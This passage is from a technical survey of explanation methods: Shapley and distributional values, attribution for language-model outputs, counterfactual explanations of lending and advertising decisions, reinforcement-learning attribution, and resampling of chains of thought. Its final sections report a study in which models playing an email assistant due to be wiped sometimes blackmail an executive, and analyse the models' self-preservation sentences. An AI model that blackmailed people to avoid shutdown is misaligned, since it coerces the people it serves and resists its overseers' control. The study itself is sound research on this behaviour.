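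With up to four classes, a reader can see all this in one plot, but with more, someone has to choose which groups to compare. The examples are small, and the estimation method assumes that the features are independent. Because everything is measured by ratios, doubling the relative probability of pneumonia has the same length whether pneumonia starts at one in a million or one in three, though a doctor would rarely treat those as equally important.

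### Distributional values

Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values*, keep ordinary probabilities and change what a contribution is. They treat the output as a random draw, which in the last row of the table comes out as flu 40% of the time, and look at how a feature changes the result of the draw. The contribution of feature i is a random variable,

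$$\xi_i=v(S\cup\{i\},\varepsilon)\ominus v(S,\varepsilon),$$

where S is the group of features that come before i in a random order, ε is random noise, and ⊖ now records which class the draw changed from and to. Both draws use the same noise. With separate noise, even a feature that does nothing would appear to change the result whenever two independent draws happened to differ.

For three or more classes, the method adds an independent random number to the logarithm of each class's probability and picks the class with the largest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, this reproduces the model's probabilities exactly. Chest pain adds log 2 to pneumonia's total relative to the others, so it can only flip a result to pneumonia. Averaged over both orders, the probability of a flip to pneumonia is 0.092 from flu and 0.067 from a cold. These figures match the class-by-class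 Shapley values, and they also show that the probability lost by flu and colds went to pneumonia. Franceschi and colleagues prove that the average of a distributional value always equals the ordinary Shapley values.

A feature's distributional value contains more information than its Shapley value when the feature has opposite effects in different cases. Consider a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two features is present, and 0 otherwise. The feature added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other lowers it back to 0, so each has a Shapley value of zero. The distributional value of each feature is +1 half the time and −1 half the time, and its probability of changing the output is 1. Cancellation also occurs outside toy models. On the iris data, Franceschi and colleagues ranked features by their probability of changing the prediction and by the usual sum of absolute Shapley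 values. The rankings differed for about 80% of the flowers, and in about a third of those cases the top-ranked feature was different.

They also tested two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences such as "She works as a" and "He works as a". Swapping the subject's sex changed the predicted job with probability 0.80 in the small version and 0.46 in the largest. The most likely change was from pilot to nurse in the small version (0.29) and from lawyer to nurse in the largest (0.07). A list of Shapley values for "nurse" would not have shown which jobs "nurse" replaced.

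A flip probability depends on an assumption about the noise. Franceschi and colleagues state that any exact way of generating the draws gives the same values, but the diagnostic model is a counterexample. Instead of using the Gumbel method, one could draw a single number between 0 and 1 and assign the lowest part of that range to flu, the next to a cold and the rest to pneumonia. Adding chest pain to a symptom-free patient would then flip flu to a cold with probability 0.083 and a cold to pneumonia with probability 0.167. The Gumbel method never flips flu to a cold, yet both methods reproduce every probability in the table. The model's probabilities with and without chest pain don't determine how often the two draws would differ. The Gumbel method is a sensible convention because it ensures that a feature that favours only pneumonia produces flips only to pneumonia.

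### Turning text into a number

The GPT-2 experiment limited the model to around a hundred possible continuations. There are far too many possible full replies to list the probability of each, so most methods reduce the output to a single number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "scalarizer" for a function that turns an output text into a number. The paper's system, MExGen, splits the input into sentences, phrases or words, alters some of them, and uses a method similar to LIME or the Shapley value to attribute the resulting changes in the number to these parts of the input.

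One scalarizer is the average log-probability of the original response,

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where y is the original response of ℓ tokens and x is the altered input. The model writes nothing new here. It only supplies the probability of each original token, given the altered input and the original tokens before it. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. The alternative is to let the model write a new response to the altered input and measure how similar it is to the original. MExGen offers several similarity measures. One compares numerical representations of the two texts (embeddings), and BERTScore compares them word by word in context. BARTScore uses a second model to judge how probable the original would be given the new text, and another scalarizer uses a model that predicts whether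 one text follows logically from the other.

These numbers can change independently. If a small change to the input leads a model to write "the firm lost money" instead of "the company made a loss", the original wording may have become much less probable even though the meaning is the same. A similarity measure could instead miss a change in meaning and score "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" as nearly identical.

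Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of input parts on news summaries and on questions about a passage. The log-probability rankings differed clearly from those of the similarity measures, which also differed among themselves. BERTScore and a variant of BARTScore had a rank correlation of 0.75 on the summaries and 0.83 on the questions, so they mostly agreed but ordered a fair number of parts differently.

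Which ranking is better depends partly on the test. The researchers deleted the parts of the input that each explanation ranked highest, then used each of three scalarizers to measure how much the output changed. An explanation generally did best when the test used the same scalarizer it did. Log-probability did well on all three tests, and the researchers recommend it when available. But when 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company compared explanations of summaries, significantly more thought BERTScore explained the model better. The survey measured which explanations people found convincing, and these may not identify the parts of the input that most affected the output.

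### Attribution for a fixed response

Much recent work uses the log-probability of a fixed response and aims for more accurate attribution with less computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines token attribution as scoring each part of the preceding text for its influence on a generated sequence. A part is influential if removing it makes that sequence less probable. The direct method, like LIME, fits a linear formula to the effects of random removals, which takes at least 32 runs of the model for each response. Exact Shapley values usually take far more runs, so *llmSHAP* (2025) compares them with variants that need fewer, including one that considers only a sliding window of neighbouring parts.

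Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, does most of its computation once, before it attributes any new responses. A language model has many attention heads, components that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and some reflect real influence better than others. AT2 learns a weight for each head from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each. It can then attribute a new response in less than half the time of a single run, about as accurately as the direct method. On questions that require combining two passages, keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the model's answers, which is some evidence that the scores are useful.

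*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs with the same response. One uses the original prompt, and the other replaces every context token to be scored with an end-of-sequence marker. The method distributes the difference in the response's total log-probability among those tokens. It works backwards through the network, and at each operation it uses the change in output divided by the change in input, whereas ordinary gradients use the slope at one point. If two multiplied quantities both change, it splits their joint effect equally, as the Shapley value did for income and loan. The token scores therefore add up to the measured difference, and readers can sum them over sentences or passages.

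Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks, using the language model Qwen3-8B. They deleted tokens in order of importance and measured how quickly the response's probability fell. DeltaTrace did best on ten tasks, and an earlier method, FlashTrace, did best on the three that required the model to look up several items at once. When the researchers hid relevant sentences among distractors, DeltaTrace recovered 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of them than FlashTrace.

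A method could score perfectly on the deletion test and still give a low score to a passage that supports the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) examines this problem. Suppose a passage correctly describes a programming command that the model also remembers from its training. Removing the passage hardly changes the response, so the passage gets a score near zero. Trinh and colleagues ranked passages for the same models before and after further training had put the knowledge into their weights. On an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.36 to 0.43 across all four methods, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

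Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because they want a passage that supports a correct answer to score highly even if the knowledge is also available elsewhere. But a score near zero is correct as a measure of whether the response depended on the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish whether a passage influenced a response from whether it supports it. People who use attributions as citations often need support, and they may discard a good source if its influence score is low.

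### Other responses the model might have given

A fixed response also hides what the model would have written instead. Suppose a chatbot has read a leaflet warning against a medicine in pregnancy, and a user wants to know whether the medicine is safe. Two invented models give the same probabilities when they have the warning, but differ without it:

| Response | Warning present, either model | Warning removed, model A | Warning removed, model B |
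|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "It is not safe" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| "Yes" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

If the response was "No", the warning adds log 0.6 − log 0.2, or 1.10, to the response's log-probability in both models. But the warning changes little more than the wording of model A's answers, whereas it prevents model B from giving dangerous advice.

Sampling many responses to each prompt makes the difference visible. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024) and *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describe a procedure that samples responses to the original prompt and to an altered one, converts them to embeddings and measures how far apart the two groups are. It then shuffles the responses between the groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. This gives an effect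 size and a p-value for the alteration. The procedure works with any model that can be sampled, but it relies on embeddings that place "No" near "It is not safe" and far from "Yes". It also tests one alteration at a time and doesn't divide the effect among the parts of the prompt. Researchers can sample in a similar way from the middle of a model's reasoning.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, combine the two approaches. They score a prompt token by comparing the probability of a fixed response with its average probability over all tokens that could take that position. The average is weighted by the model's probability for each token there, so the baseline comes from the model itself. They then substitute the most likely replacements one by one, collect the new responses and measure how varied they are. Tokens with scores far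 from zero tended to produce more varied responses. The test covered seven prompts and eight models, all with fewer than two billion parameters.

### The case for a single number

One could object that ordinary attribution is enough for all of this. Any precise question about a model's output can be answered with a number, so one only has to choose the right number to attribute. To study a whole class of responses, one can set g to 1 for responses in that class and 0 for all others, then attribute the average of g over the responses the model might give. If g is 1 for both negative replies about the medicine, removing the warning leaves the average at 0.9 in model A but lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3 in model B. To study the model's confidence, one can attribute the entropy of its output. To explain why a model wrote one token and not a better one, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026)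 attributes the model's preference between the two. On this view, the class-by-class explanation of chest pain misled because it used the wrong numbers. Shapley compositions fit the argument too, since they consist of ordinary Shapley values for log-ratios.

This argument is largely right, and there is evidence that the choice of which number to explain sometimes matters little. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, measured the influence of earlier tokens on three aspects of a model's next-token prediction: the score of one particular token, the whole distribution, and the model's confidence. They tested each measure by removing the tokens it ranked highest and recording how far the correct token's log-probability fell. The measures for the whole distribution and for confidence ignore which token is correct, but the better of the two beat the best existing gradient method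 in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Their lead over the measure for one token was often small. The test covered only the next token, so this result doesn't contradict MExGen's finding that the choice changes rankings for longer texts.

But choosing a number doesn't guarantee that attributing it will answer the question. The model that returns 1 when exactly one of two features is present gives the same output with both features as with neither. Any number computed from that output is also the same in both cases, so the two Shapley values sum to zero, and since the features are interchangeable, each is zero. The answer to "How often does this feature change the output?" is 1, but no scalarizer makes the Shapley value equal 1. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with gradients. The natural measure of how far a distribution has moved is zero at the original input and positive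 around it, so its slope there is zero for every token. They had to use its curvature instead.

The argument also assumes that someone has already made the question precise. A user who wants to know why a chatbot gave a certain reply may care about its meaning, its wording or what it left out, and each of these leads to a different number to explain. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* shows how much judgement it can take to make the question precise. It looks for a better token among the model's ten most probable ones, then among those of a stronger related model, and the researchers supply one by hand if both searches fail. Liu and colleagues accept that each choice of direction in their method "defines a new explanandum".

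Franceschi and colleagues prefer to keep the distribution and choose the summary afterwards. For text, a developer can similarly store the responses sampled for each altered prompt. If a question about tone or safety comes up later, she can rescore them. She would have to run the model again if she had kept only the log-probabilities of one reply.

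## Explaining a decision instead of a score

A lender that knows an applicant's risk score still has to decide whether to lend. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as refusing everyone who scores 0.50 or more. Other rules weigh costs and benefits. A lender may accept a fairly risky applicant who will pay a high interest rate. A shop may choose who gets a promotion by multiplying the probability that each customer will buy something by the likely size of the purchase. A decision can therefore depend on several scores and on the rules that combine them.

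Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, argue that explaining decisions is a different task from explaining predictions. A feature can have a large attribution for the score and no effect on the decision, and attributions don't show which changes would have reversed the decision. The first lending model illustrates both points. The applicant with both warning signs scores 0.60, and would score 0.20 without the low income, 0.30 without the large loan and 0.10 without either. What would have to change for the lender to accept her depends on the threshold:

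| Lender refuses at or above | Changes that reverse the refusal | Attribution of the score (income, loan) | Attribution of the refusal (income, loan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Either one alone | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Income alone | 0.30, 0.20 | 1, 0 |
| 0.15 | Both together | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The score's attributions are the same in every row because the threshold is not part of the model. With a threshold of 0.25, the lender refuses every low earner and accepts everyone else, so the size of the loan never affects the decision, even though its attribution is still 0.20.

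One remedy is to attribute the decision itself, counting a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0, which gives the values in the last column. The loan now correctly gets zero in the middle row, but the top and bottom rows are identical, even though the applicant needs only one change in the top row and both in the bottom row. The second warning sign added causes the refusal when the threshold is 0.50, and the first does when it is 0.15. Each feature is added first half the time and second half the time, so the averages are equal.

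Opposite effects can also cancel out, as they did in the model that returns 1 when exactly one of two features is present. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a system with three features in which changing any one of them reverses the decision, even though the third feature's attribution is zero.

### Counterfactual explanations

Their alternative is the counterfactual explanation, a set of features that together made the difference. Let C(I) = c be the decision for input I, and let I′(E) be the same input after replacing the features in the set E with chosen comparison values. Then E is a counterfactual explanation if

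$$C(I'(E))\neq c\quad\text{and}\quad C(I'(E'))=c\ \text{ for every }E'\subsetneq E.$$

The first condition requires that changing the whole set changes the decision. The second requires that changing only part of it does not, which excludes unnecessary features. An explanation need not be the shortest one available, so a decision can have one explanation with a single feature and another with three, as long as neither contains the other. In the lending example, the applicant has two explanations, {income} and {loan}, at a threshold of 0.50, but only one, {income, loan}, at 0.15.

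Checking every set takes too long when there are many features, so Fernández-Loría and colleagues use the score to guide a search. The search first replaces each feature on its own. At each step, it takes the set of replacements that lowers the score the most. If the decision hasn't changed, it adds each remaining feature to that set in turn. If the decision has changed, it checks whether a smaller part of the set would also change it, records the explanation and ignores any later set that contains that explanation. With the threshold at 0.15, replacing income gives 0.20 and replacing the loan gives 0.30, so the application is still refused in both cases. The search therefore extends {income} to {income, loan}, which lowers the score to 0.10, and the application is accepted.

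The search stops after 30 steps by default and can miss explanations. Users can also assign a penalty to each change, and the search then favours sets of changes that lower the score most per unit of penalty. If a system warns a man about his risk of a heart attack, telling him that it would not have warned a woman is little use. Giving a change of sex an infinite penalty directs the search towards his daily habits.

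### Three comparisons with SHAP

Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared their method with SHAP in three simulated businesses. The first was a lender, built from data on 71,938 Lending Club loans. A logistic regression predicted the probability of default from 12 features, and the lender refused anyone above 23%. SHAP, applied to the decision, ranked the loan amount first for all four refused applicants they examined. It also gave the first and fourth applicants the same most important features. But the first had six counterfactual explanations and the fourth had fifteen, and they shared only one, that the loan was too large.

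The researchers then allowed only the fourth applicant's loan amount and income to change. SHAP gave each a value of 0.5, and changing either one reversed the decision. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, both had to change to reverse the decision, but SHAP still gave each 0.5. This is the same ambiguity as in the lending table, but in a model trained on real data.

However, counterfactual explanations depend on the comparison values, just as attributions depend on the baseline. The first applicant asked for $16,122 more than the average borrower, but only $123 more than expected for similar applicants whom the lender accepted. With the second comparison, the loan amount was no longer an explanation, and the only one left was an income $32,568 lower than expected.

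The second business used Facebook Likes to advertise to people over 50. Its model covered 587,745 users and 10,822 pages, and the business targeted anyone with a predicted probability above 41.1%. One target was a 34-year-old with 64 Likes and a probability of 42%. In five sampling runs of SHAP, only the page for Paul McCartney was among the three most important every time. The top three stayed the same across runs only with eight times as many samples, which took 21 seconds per run. The counterfactual search took a tenth of a second and showed that removing any one of several Likes, such as Elvis Presley or Neil Young, would have stopped the advertisement.

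This case is weaker evidence about what makes a good explanation, because it mostly concerns computing time. The model was again a logistic regression, and one can attribute its log-odds exactly without sampling. The user was also barely over the threshold, so removing one Like was enough.

The third business was a charity that calculated each household's expected donation by multiplying the predicted probability of donating by the predicted amount, then wrote to the 5% of households with the highest expected donations. For one of these households, only one feature was among the five most important for both predictions. The average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value for the predicted amount but appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of the decision to write. Part of this mismatch arises because SHAP was applied to each prediction separately, while the counterfactuals explained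 the decision. Applying SHAP to the expected donation would have been a fairer comparison, though it still wouldn't show which changes reverse the decision. The three studies examine a few decisions closely and don't measure how often the two methods disagree.

### Why this rather than that

A counterfactual explanation compares what happened with something that did not happen, and some philosophers think ordinary explanations do too. In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, Bas van Fraassen (1980) considers the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" It could mean why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of giving it back to Eve. "He was hungry" answers only the second question. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class, which people usually leave to context.

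Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* explains how the answer depends on the alternative, or foil. A drought may explain why India had a famine in one year and not in others, but it can't explain why India had a famine when other countries with droughts did not. That may be because the Indian government had not stored enough food. In Lipton's account, a good answer usually names a cause that was present in the actual case and had no counterpart in the foil.

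This also makes explanations more useful. If a car is belching black smoke, many causes of the smoke also make the car run normally, and removing one of them might stop the engine. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally leads to the part that needs repair.

Suppose the lender's threshold is 0.50 and a refused applicant asks why the lender accepted her neighbour but not her. The neighbour earns as little as she does but wants a smaller loan, so the answer is the size of her loan. If she asks the same about her sister, who wants an equally large loan but earns more, the answer is her income. The two answers are compatible because the questions have different foils. The comparison values in a counterfactual explanation also serve as a foil, so it makes sense that replacing the average borrower with a similar one changed the Lending Club explanation.

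Choosing a foil is harder when a system has more than two options. A lender might accept an application, refuse it or send it to a member of staff. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' definition counts any change of decision, so an explanation could tell a refused applicant only how to get a manual review. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) notes that people often don't mention the outcome they expected because they consider it obvious, and that the simplest solution is to ask them. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes a continuing dispute among philosophers over whether all scientific explanations are contrastive. Decisions are easier to explain contrastively because the system's other options supply the alternatives.

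### Choosing among many counterfactuals

The fifteen explanations for the fourth Lending Club applicant are all true, so somebody has to choose which to show. Many methods choose the one closest to the actual input, but *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot with 20 people in which this matched participants' preferences in only 63.81% of cases. Fernández-Loría and colleagues would rank the explanations by relevance or cost, which works if the person choosing wants to help the applicant.

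Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that applicants may want recourse, meaning a better decision next time, or may want to contest the decision already made. For recourse, a rejected job applicant needs to know of a change she can make, such as doing another internship. To contest the decision, she may need to know that the system would have accepted her if she had been white. She can't change her race, but that fact is evidence of discrimination, even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision.

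Testing one trait at a time is not enough to rule out discrimination. A system might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept her if both were. The lending threshold of 0.15 has the same structure. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of traits. Such tests can also miss discrimination through a related feature, such as a postcode, which stays the same when only race is changed.

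An employer accused of discrimination has a motive to mention the internship and leave out race. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that outside auditors can rarely detect such selection. Even with full access to the procedure, they may not be able to tell a deliberate choice from an innocent one, because so many valid counterfactuals exist. The paper recommends setting standard, reproducible procedures in advance. Huang and Grote would instead let applicants test their own counterfactuals, with help from a case worker. They would limit the number of queries, since unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private data.

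Another complaint is that a counterfactual explanation doesn't rank the changes it contains. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) proposes giving each change an importance score, and cites a study in which consumers preferred feature importance to counterfactuals. This combines the two kinds of explanation, since the counterfactual identifies the changes and the scores show how much each contributes.

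### Counterfactuals that describe impossible people

Changing some features and leaving the rest alone can produce a person who could not exist, such as a pregnant man or someone whose income has doubled while their savings stayed the same. Even when the combination is possible, the applicant may have no way to make the changes. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) addresses this with experts' rules about which changes are feasible and with further constraints inferred from causal patterns in the data.

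Making a counterfactual explanation realistic can conflict with keeping its changes small. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on 18 datasets and found none that was best at everything. Some of the methods that made the smallest changes produced combinations of features that are rare among real people. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that certain sets of desirable properties can't be satisfied together, so better algorithms can't remove every such conflict. There is also little agreement on how to weigh the properties. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), the field has no clear guidelines beyond checking that the decision changes.

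Another approach is to change the model. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains models so that their counterfactuals look more like real cases. By its measure, the counterfactuals' implausibility fell by around 10% on three real tabular datasets but did not fall significantly on two others.

Whether an unrealistic counterfactual is a fault depends on its purpose. Markou and colleagues say their method should avoid suggesting, for example, that an applicant change race to secure a job offer. That is sensible for recourse, but it would remove the counterfactual that Huang and Grote want a rejected applicant to have. An input that describes nobody can still show correctly what the system responded to, although it becomes misleading when someone reads it as advice.

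### What one counterfactual shows about other cases

A counterfactual explanation shows how the system treats at least one other input. If a smaller loan would have reversed the applicant's refusal, the system would accept a neighbour who asked for that smaller loan and matched her in every other feature. The explanation doesn't show how the system would treat someone who earns a little less, or how large a loan the applicant could have had. Finding that limit requires a different kind of counterfactual, one that finds the smallest change in a feature's value that would reverse the decision, rather than a set of features to replace.

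Giving a range of values may help. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. Some saw feature importance scores, some a single counterfactual, and some counterfactuals with a range for each feature. Only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than people who had no explanation, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another. No kind of explanation made a significant difference when participants predicted the model's own estimates for new houses.

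Counterfactuals may also fail on a new version of the system. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of how equally accurate models differ, reports that a counterfactual for one such model often fails on another. A lender that retrains its model could therefore refuse an applicant again after she has spent a year following its advice.

Some methods look for changes that would reverse many decisions at once. In Furman and colleagues' tests, a method that searched for a single fixed change for everybody succeeded for only 17% of people in a census dataset. A method that chose separate changes for different groups was about as successful as those that treat each person separately. However, its changes were less realistic, because a change that suits the middle of a group can give people at its edges unusual combinations of features.

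## Explaining a sequence of actions or a chain of reasoning

A lender decides on each application once, whereas a program that adjusts a patient's drug dose every morning acts repeatedly. If it lowers the dose on Monday, that choice will affect Tuesday's readings and every later dose. Someone who asks why the patient had recovered by the end of the month is asking about the whole series of doses. Attributing Monday's dose to Monday's readings would explain one step, but it wouldn't show whether that dose mattered for the recovery, because the program may have made up for a bad dose the next day.

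### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

In reinforcement learning, the program (the agent) observes the state of its environment, which consists of features such as the patient's readings. Its policy π gives the probability π(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Each action brings a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards from that point on, often with less weight on later ones. A value function estimates the expected return from each state. Beechey and colleagues use these quantities to separate three explanation targets:

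| Target | Number to attribute | What changes when a feature is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Probability of an action in this state | The agent's choice of action |
| Outcome | Expected return from this state | The agent's action here, and through it perhaps the return |
| Prediction | Estimate of the expected return | Only the estimate, since the agent still acts on every feature |

Each target is one number at one state, so it has Shapley values. To hide features, Beechey and colleagues average over the states that the agent visits and that match the features still visible. If C is the set of visible features, the action probability and the estimated return become

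$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(S,a)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[\hat v(S)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr].$$

For outcomes, the payoff for C is the agent's expected return if it uses the averaged action probabilities whenever it is in state s and follows its normal policy everywhere else.

Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the second points left and gives it as 2 miles. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. At the second, a wrong turn ends the trip. Each turn costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A sign's direction and its distance get the same Shapley value as each other in every case:

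| | Behaviour (the turn taken) | Outcome (return) | Prediction (estimated return) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

The car should turn right at one junction and left at the other, so with the whole sign hidden it takes the correct turn with probability 0.5. Either feature alone identifies the junction and raises this probability to 1, so the two features share the increase. At the first junction, a wrong turn doesn't reduce the return. At the second, guessing gives an average return of 4, halfway between 9 and −1, so seeing the sign raises the average return by 5. With the sign hidden, the predicted return is 8.5, the average of the two junctions' returns, and it falls to 8 once a feature identifies the first junction. The first sign therefore determines which way the car turns and lowers the predicted return, but has no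 effect on the actual return.

These values depend on what the car would do without a feature. If it reads only the arrow and guesses when the arrow is hidden, direction gets 0.5 for behaviour and distance gets 0. Beechey and colleagues' averaging still gives distance half the credit, because distance and direction are perfectly correlated on this route. The same kind of averaging led SHAP to credit seven measurements that a diabetes model did not use.

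### Attributing a value function

Several earlier studies tried to explain agents by applying SHAP to their value functions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) argues that this explains neither the agent's performance nor its behaviour. A value function gives the expected return of an agent that sees every feature. If the agent could not see a feature, it might act differently and get a different return, but applying SHAP to the value function does not account for this.

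They demonstrate the problem on a grid of four squares where the best move is always north. The return is 8 from either lower square and 9 from either upper one. In a lower square, the vertical coordinate gets an attribution of −0.5, because knowing it reduces the estimated return from 8.5 to 8. But an agent that couldn't see the coordinate would still go north and earn 8, so the coordinate contributes nothing to the agent's behaviour or performance.

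The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. Its value function is therefore zero everywhere, and so is every attribution of it, even when the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent has to block the third. The outcome attribution gives most of the credit to those two marks, since an agent that couldn't see them would probably lose.

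The later framework still uses value-function attributions, but as explanations of predictions. These explanations can be useful in their own right. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, an agent guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is right. This clue has a positive attribution for the next guess and for the return, because it narrows down the code. Its attribution for the predicted return is negative, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of zero would have left only one.

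People can easily read too much into Shapley values, even when the values explain the right target. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained at length why a simulated taxi's vertical position mattered more to its performance than its horizontal position. They later found that they had swapped the two values by accident, and conceded that their explanation had considered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

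Averaging the attributions of its steps also fails to explain a whole run. Beechey and colleagues prove that, over the states an agent visits, the average attribution for any action is exactly zero, because the baseline is an average over those same states. In the driving example, the direction of the sign adds 0.25 to the probability of turning right at the first junction and subtracts 0.25 at the second. Attributions for predictions cancel in the same way. Outcome attributions don't have to cancel. The 2023 paper also describes a version that hides a feature in every state to measure how much the agent depends on it throughout the task.

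The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows in proportion to the number of states and doubles with every added feature. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) instead trains neural networks to estimate the values for all states at once. On a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged on a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, but nobody can compute the exact values for that version, so the accuracy of the estimates is unknown. Beechey and Şimşek have not yet tested whether the explanations help people.

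### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain can run to hundreds of sentences. The model draws each token at random from its output distribution, so the same prompt usually produces a different chain each time. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) argues that a single chain is "fundamentally inadequate" for explaining how a model reached its answer. A sentence just before a decision may look like the reason for it, even though the model might have made the same decision without it.

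Nobody can list all the possible chains, but it is possible to keep the first part of one and have the model write the rest many times. To measure the importance of sentence Sᵢ, Macar and colleagues compare two sets of continuations. One set keeps the sentence. The other starts just before it, so the model writes some other sentence Tᵢ in its place, and the researchers use only those cases where Tᵢ has a different meaning. The importance is

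$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{KL}\bigl[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\bigr],$$

where A is the final response with the sentence kept and A′ is the response after resampling. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose a model ends in blackmail 80% of the time with a sentence and 40% of the time without it, and otherwise does nothing. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. The number does not show in which direction the sentence pushed.

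Models often come back to an idea after someone removes it, and the basic measure can then make an important idea look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience. They resample from the sentence's position and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there and repeat until the idea no longer returns. The resilience is the number of rounds the idea survives. A second importance measure, which they call importance++, uses only the continuations in which the idea never comes back:

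$$\text{importance++}(S_i)=D_{KL}\bigl[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid \forall j\ge i:\ T_j\not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A_{S_i})\,\bigr].$$

### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario from earlier Anthropic research. A model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. It can learn from its inbox that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Models sometimes respond by threatening to expose the affair. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 chains that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Another language model sorted the final responses into six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance, and labelled the role of each sentence.

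Some sentences seem to state a motive, such as "My primary goal is survival." These self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a shift of two to four percentage points if blackmail and its alternative were equally likely. Sentences that proposed a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat, had noticeably higher values. The basic measure, which doesn't allow for repetition, had given all kinds of sentence roughly the same importance.

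The self-preservation result is good evidence that these sentences did not cause the blackmail, but much weaker evidence about whether the models acted to preserve themselves. Removing the sentences leaves the emails, which still contain the news that Kyle will wipe Alex. A model could act on that news without writing about survival, just as a model that has already learned a fact doesn't depend on the passage that supports it.

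Macar and colleagues accept that their method treats the model as a black box and can't show what happens inside it. They still consider the result suggestive. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token, so for complicated decisions it may have to write down its goals and conclusions.

The higher figure for plans also needs careful interpretation. Importance++ excludes every continuation in which the idea returns, and a chain that never mentions a plan to blackmail someone is very unlikely to end in blackmail. When an idea is very resilient, the few continuations without it may also be unusual in other ways.

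Both measures depend on an automated test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The researchers convert sentences to embeddings and count two as different if their similarity is below the median. About half of all comparisons therefore count as different, however close their meanings are. Embeddings can also miss a negation, so replacing "I should threaten him" with "I should not threaten him" might not count as a change.

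### Natural and inserted edits

A simpler way to test a chain of reasoning is to write a new sentence into it and see what happens. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would be unlikely to produce the sentence at that point. An on-policy edit uses a sentence that the model produced there. To make one, they sample many next sentences and keep those with the intended meaning.

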